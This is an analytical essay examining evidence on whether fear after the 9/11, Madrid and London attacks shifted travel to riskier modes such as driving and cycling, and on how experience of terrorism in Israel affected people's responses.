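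In 2001 Americans drove about 820 miles a month per inhabitant. Total traffic in late 2001 was 2.9% higher than a year earlier and the population was about 1% larger, so driving per inhabitant rose by about 1.9%, or 16 miles a month. This increase is less than 60% of the average increase across states, which suggests that driving per inhabitant grew most in states with few people.

The state average also seems too high for the nation, given how many people stopped flying. On average, states' driving rose by 17.3 miles per inhabitant more than the usual 9.9. If all of the roughly 7.5 million people a month who stopped flying had each driven the length of an average flight alone, they would have added only about 19 miles per inhabitant. If Sivak and Flannagan were right that some flights were not replaced by drives and that families shared cars, the real addition was much smaller.

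Small states also make the death figures erratic. In a state of half a million people, one more death a month is an increase of two per million, nearly twice the average rise across all states. If the excess of 1.35 deaths per million applied to the whole country, it would mean about 1,150 deaths in three months, more than three times Gigerenzer's estimate. Weighting states equally may account for some of the gap. The rest probably comes from measuring the increase from late 2000, as Sivak and Flannagan did for their estimate of 1,018, instead of from a five-year average.

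### What distance from New York measures

Neither group had data on people's feelings, so both used closeness to the attacks as a stand-in. Su and colleagues treated it as a sign of stress that made people drive badly, while Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer treated it as a sign of fear that made people avoid planes. Researchers cannot use distance to tell these feelings apart. Distance also reflects ordinary geography, because cities near New York are close together and people who give up a short flight can more easily drive instead.

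Distance from New York is only a rough guide, even to distress. Schuster, Stein and colleagues (2001) interviewed 560 adults three to five days after the attacks for *A National Survey of Stress Reactions*, and 44% had at least one substantial symptom of stress. The rate was highest near New York and fell with distance, but people throughout the country reported symptoms. The *Nationwide longitudinal study of psychological responses to September 11* found that 17% of Americans outside New York City still had symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to the attacks about two months later.

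Su and colleagues cited a survey by Schlenger and colleagues, which the research institute RTI summarises. In the second month after the attacks, 11.2% of people who had been in the New York area probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 4.3% of Americans overall. Around Washington, where the hijackers had hit the Pentagon, the figure was 2.7%. Rates of general distress were closer, at 16.6% in New York and 11.1% outside the major cities, and the differences were not statistically significant. People who had watched more television coverage reported more symptoms, though distressed people may also have watched more.

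News of an attack may affect driving far away from it. Brace's *Traffic Accidents Increase the Day After a Mass Shooting* describes a Harvard Medical School study of ten of the deadliest American mass shootings between 2008 and 2023. Road deaths rose by 14.3% the day after a shooting, consistently across the country. The researchers could not tell whether the news distressed drivers or distracted them. Comparing states near an attack with distant ones would miss most of such an effect, because it would appear in both.

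The lack of a correlation between closeness to New York and extra deaths is weaker evidence against the stress hypothesis than it appears. If severe stress was concentrated around New York, it should not matter for road deaths whether a state is 1,000 or 2,500 miles away, yet the extra 1,500 miles still affects the correlation. The distances were also rough, since the researchers measured them to a point near the middle of each state, which makes New Jersey closer to New York City than New York State is.

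### More deaths per mile

If people had driven more but no worse, deaths per mile should have stayed about the same. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer found that the rate rose by 4.2% in the last three months of 2001, and by 10.7% in the Northeast. Nationally, it had fallen in the same months of the two previous years. The researchers acknowledged that the increase was consistent with the stress hypothesis, even though their state comparison pointed to extra driving.

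Much of the national rise in deaths per mile in late 2001 may have been a return to normal after an unusually safe autumn in 2000. The rate had fallen by 1.3% in late 1999 and by 5.4% in late 2000, so the 4.2% rise left it about 1.4% below its level two years before. If it had instead fallen by 1.3% in both 2000 and 2001, it would have ended only about 1% lower than it did.

This is a less likely explanation for the Northeast. Even if deaths per mile there had also fallen by 5.4% in late 2000, a rise of 10.7% would have left them nearly 5% above their level in late 1999. But post-traumatic stress disorder alone is unlikely to account for the rise. If the whole Northeast had been as badly affected as the New York area, about seven more people in every hundred would have had the disorder than in the country as a whole. Those extra seven would have had to become about two and a half times as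 likely to cause a death on the road. For stress to explain the rise, milder stress would have had to affect many more drivers, or drinking would have had to make a small number of them very dangerous.

People who drove instead of flying could also have raised deaths per mile without driving any worse than usual. A family of four in one car adds no more vehicle miles than a driver alone, but a crash can kill more people. Tired drivers on unfamiliar roads are also at greater risk. The Northeast figure is the best sign that something besides extra mileage raised deaths, and it could reflect frightened people driving badly, full cars on long journeys, or both.

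## Tests after the Madrid and London bombings

The American evidence comes from a single attack. After the bombings of public transport in Madrid and London, researchers could check whether passengers there also avoided the kind of transport that terrorists had attacked, and whether the alternatives they chose were more dangerous.

### Madrid: fewer train journeys but no extra driving

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. In *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, López-Rousseau (2005) tested the dread hypothesis with Spanish data on train travel, highway traffic and fatal highway crashes, comparing March and April 2004 with the same months a year earlier. The economist Thomas Baumert gives the results in his chapter of *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks* (2010), von Winterfeldt and Prager's collection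 of studies on London, Madrid and Tokyo.

| Change from a year earlier | Average of the previous 12 months | March 2004 | April 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train travel | +1% | −4% | −6% |
| Highway traffic | −1% | −1% | −3% |

The March figure understates the initial reaction because it includes ten days before the bombings. If train travel grew by the usual 1% in those ten days, it must have fallen by about 6% in the rest of the month, as much as in April.

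Spaniards therefore avoided trains, as the hypothesis predicts, but highway traffic did not rise as it should have if they were driving instead. Fatal highway crashes also fell. Without extra driving there was no reason to expect extra deaths, so the result is evidence against a switch from trains to cars in Spain, but not against the avoidance of trains.

López-Rousseau's result is fairly weak evidence even against the idea that people switched from trains to cars. If long-distance trains carried a twentieth as much travel as the highways, and every missing train passenger had driven alone, highway traffic would have grown by only about 0.35%. Its growth rate changed by two percentage points between March and April, so López-Rousseau could have detected only a large shift to cars.

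The fall in fatal crashes also gives no support to the stress hypothesis, though a national total could hide an increase around Madrid.

### Commuter trains are a poor match for flights

Baumert objected that López-Rousseau had used figures for long-distance trains, although the terrorists had bombed commuter trains. Long-distance trains make a better comparison with American flights, but their passengers had less reason to feel threatened. However, the same terrorists planted a bomb on the line from Madrid to Seville on 2 April, which may have deterred some long-distance passengers.

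The railway authorities let Baumert see the commuter figures. He reports a significant fall in passenger numbers, which did not recover until September 2004. That suggests people avoided commuter trains for much longer than the two months López-Rousseau found for long-distance ones. However, Baumert doesn't give the figures or mention adjusting for the summer, when fewer people commute.

Commuters who switch from suburban trains to cars mostly add traffic to roads in and around the city. López-Rousseau's highway data could miss these trips, and Baumert could not obtain figures for car traffic within Madrid. Nobody has therefore tested whether the passengers most directly affected by the bombings started driving instead.

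People who avoided the trains also did not switch to buses or the metro in obvious numbers. On the day of the attacks, metro use was 21% lower than on the three previous working days, and bus use was about 8% lower. Both rose sharply the next day, when crowds travelled to a demonstration against the bombings. The following week, five metro lines near the attacks carried slightly fewer passengers than usual. Baumert concluded that people who avoided the trains had probably stayed at home, though a modest shift would be hard to see in a metro system that carried about 2.3 million passengers a day.

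### Why Spaniards might not have driven instead

López-Rousseau suggested that the Madrid attack was a smaller shock than 9/11, that Spain had less of a car culture, and that decades of terrorism had made Spaniards less easily alarmed. Gigerenzer added that good public transport let them return to the trains quickly. Both proposed these explanations after seeing the result, and the Spanish study tested none of them.

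Researchers later compared car ownership in Spain, which had 586 registered cars per 1,000 people in 2004, with that in the United States, which had 808 in 2001. The difference fits Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's finding that driving rose more in American states with more cars per inhabitant. But Spain still had nearly three-quarters as many cars per person, so one would expect some people to have driven instead of taking the train, though fewer than switched to driving in the United States. A comparison of two countries also can't show that car ownership explains their different responses, because they differ in many other ways.

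The public transport explanation has less support. If commuters took until September to return, good services did not bring them back quickly. If people instead switched to buses and the metro rather than driving, those services should have gained passengers, but Baumert found no lasting gain.

Experience of terrorism might explain why relatively few Spaniards gave up trains, but it doesn't explain why those few didn't drive instead. Someone frightened enough to avoid a train still has to choose between driving, taking a bus and staying at home.

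### London: fewer Underground journeys and more cycling

On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked three Underground trains and a bus in London, killing 52 people. Few Londoners could easily switch to driving, since 80% of people working in the centre commuted by public transport and only 11% by car. Press reports of a surge in bicycle sales led Ayton and colleagues to look at cycling, which is much more dangerous than the Underground. They cite an estimate for 2004 of 153 deaths per billion trips by bicycle and nine on the Underground, where most deaths are suicides or involve trespassers.

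The researchers estimated what would have happened without the attacks by fitting a separate straight line to past figures for each month or four-week period. The projection for August 2005, for example, extends the trend of previous Augusts, which allows for both the season and long-term change. The Underground and cyclist-casualty projections used ten earlier years, and the car-casualty projection used five. Records of cycling did not go back far enough, so they also included some later years.

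| Measure | Projected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground journeys, late June 2005–March 2006 | 788.8 million | 733.2 million | −7.1% |
| Cyclists counted on main roads, same period | 932,168 | 1,030,806 | +10.6% |
| Cyclist casualties, July–December 2005 | 1,390 | 1,604 | +15.4% |
| Car casualties, July–December 2005 | 7,674 | 7,502 | −2.2% |

The fall in Underground travel is well established. In another chapter of von Winterfeldt and Prager's collection, Prager and colleagues estimated that it fell by 8.3% over about four months, after allowing for station closures, delays, weather and the economy. They attributed 18% of the lost journeys to reduced service and most of the rest to a greater sense of risk.

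Events later in July are good evidence that fear played a part. On 21 July four more bombers failed to detonate their main charges, and the next day police killed an innocent man. Nobody died in the failed bombings and no more stations closed, yet the shortfall in journeys grew from 14.1% in the first two weeks after the original attacks to 18.3% in the next two. Inconvenience is a much weaker explanation here than for American air travel, because the Underground introduced no airport-style security and was restoring its service at the time.

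### How solid are the 214 extra casualties?

The evidence that the attacks led to more cycling injuries is much less certain. Ayton and colleagues compared how far casualties exceeded the projections in each half of 2005 and obtained a p-value of 0.032, which would mean that a difference this large should arise by chance about 3% of the time. But their test treats the 1,390 projected casualties as if they were recorded injuries, so it doesn't account for the main uncertainty, which is whether the trend of the previous ten years would have continued. August was the only month clearly outside the range they expected.

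Because the researchers also tested car casualties, a strict correction for two comparisons would require a p-value below 0.025. Cyclist casualties had already exceeded the projection by 35 in the first half of the year. If the projection remained too low by the same percentage, that would account for about 39 of the 214 extra casualties and leave about 175.

Fasolo, Ni and Phillips, of the London School of Economics, found no unusual increase in cyclist casualties. In their figures, casualties in the second half of 2005 were 1.13 times those in the first half, close to the ratios of 1.09 to 1.16 in the three previous years. Ayton and colleagues' counts give a ratio of 1.24. Both groups used official casualty data, so the ratios should agree. If the ratio were 1.13 and the first-half count stayed the same, the excess over the projection would shrink from 214 to about 69.

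Ayton and colleagues counted all casualties, including minor injuries, because so few London cyclists die. There were about 16 deaths a year among some 3,500 casualties, so 214 extra casualties would normally include about one death. Fasolo and colleagues' figures show 21 cyclist deaths in 2005, up from eight the year before, but slightly more than half came before July. The bombings may have indirectly led to more injuries in London, but there is no sign that they led to nearly as many deaths as Gigerenzer estimated for the United States.

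There is also no direct evidence that the new cyclists had previously taken the Underground. About 1.1 million people a day travelled into central London by Underground and about 18,000 by bicycle. Applying the percentage changes to those numbers gives roughly 78,000 fewer Underground passengers and 1,900 more cyclists. Even if every additional cyclist had switched from the Underground, they would account for only one in forty of the lost passengers.

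Many people may have travelled less. In surveys cited by Prager and colleagues, about 30% of respondents planned to travel less within two weeks of the bombings, and 19% reported doing so in 2006. Weekend trips, which are more often optional, fell most. In one July week, weekday Underground use was 12.8% lower than a year earlier, and weekend use was 32.7% lower.

Some of the extra cycling may have been due to the daily charge for driving into central London, which rose from £5 to £8 on 4 July, three days before the attacks. The increase gave drivers a reason to cycle, although it should also have encouraged them to use the Underground. Ayton and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to see a rival explanation for the whole pattern, and the charge cannot explain why Underground travel fell. But it could explain part of the rise in cycling, and the argument that the attacks led to the injuries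 depends on that rise.

The car figures are evidence against a large effect of stress on driving. In London, where people should have been most distressed, a 10% rise would have meant about 770 more casualties in six months. Instead, casualties were slightly below the projection. Lighter traffic in central London could have hidden slightly worse driving, but probably not a 10% rise in casualties.

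### Does experience of terrorism weaken the response?

Londoners avoided the Underground after the 2005 bombings, even though the city had endured decades of bombings by Irish republicans. The initial drop in Underground travel was comparable in size to the fall in American air travel after 9/11, but it faded sooner, and the shortfall was down to about 6% by mid-September 2005. Both experience of earlier attacks and the need to get to work might have helped Londoners recover.

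Past bombings may also be a poor measure of experience with terrorism. *Societal Responses to Terrorist Attacks* (Spilerman and Stecklov, 2009) describes attacks as rare in both Western Europe and the United States. Israel provides a better test because attacks there continued for years.

*The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response* (Yechiam, Barron and Erev, 2005) compared foreign and Israeli hotel guests during the wave of attacks that began in autumn 2000. In October 2000, nights booked by foreigners fell by almost 60%, and nights booked by Israelis fell by about 10%. A year later, foreign stays had fallen by a further 80%, while Israeli stays had risen by 20% even though the attacks continued.

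The researchers argued that people learn from going out and coming home unharmed. In a telephone survey of 152 residents of Haifa, 40% recalled planning to visit restaurants less often, but 42% of them said they had changed their minds, after about a month on average. Only one person reported the opposite change.

But foreigners could easily choose another country, whereas Israelis were exposed to attacks at home anyway. Hotels also cut their prices, although Israeli bookings kept rising after the best deals had ended. Nobody measured fear, so Israelis may have been just as afraid as foreigners but decided that staying at home wasn't worth it.

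Yechiam and colleagues therefore tested their idea in a laboratory, where 78 students chose between two small losses. The safe option usually cost two agorot (hundredths of an Israeli shekel) and occasionally eight. The risky one usually cost one agora but had a 0.5% chance of costing 200, about 44 US cents at the time. On average, the two options cost almost the same. Students who only read the odds and divided 100 choices between the options in advance took the risky one 42% of the time. Those who knew the same odds but saw the result of each choice took it 69% of the time.

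The second group also became more willing to take the risk, choosing it in 58% of trials in the first half and 67% in the second. Both figures are below the reported overall rate of 69%, so at least one of the three must be wrong. Losing 44 cents is also hardly comparable to dying in a bombing. The experiment makes it plausible that people become less cautious when nothing bad happens, but it doesn't show how much such experience reduces dread.

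If this kind of learning matters, it should happen faster among train commuters than among occasional flyers, because a commuter who keeps travelling has ten uneventful journeys a week, while an occasional flyer may have only two a year. This could help explain why Londoners returned to the Underground sooner than Americans returned to flying, even if Londoners' earlier experience of terrorism made no difference.

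Other evidence from Israel suggests that people continue to react strongly to attacks. In unpublished work that von Winterfeldt and Prager describe, Becker and Rubinstein estimated that an attack reduced bus travel by about 30% for two months and that people took more taxis. They did not examine road deaths. In Tokyo, which had no comparable experience of terrorism, a nerve-gas attack on the subway in March 1995 killed 12 people but caused no significant fall in monthly passenger numbers. Slow buses and congested roads gave passengers few good alternatives. This suggests that having another way to travel matters at least as much as being used to terrorism.

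In their longer study of Israeli roads, Stecklov and Goldstein tested directly whether drivers got used to attacks. The rise in fatal accidents after an attack should have shrunk as attacks accumulated if drivers were getting used to them, or grown if drivers were becoming more sensitive. They found neither pattern clearly. The response persisted but became quicker, which they thought might mean that people were learning from one another how to react.

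Their result does not contradict the hotel figures, because the two studies measured different behaviour. People can decide to go out again while attacks still affect how they drive.
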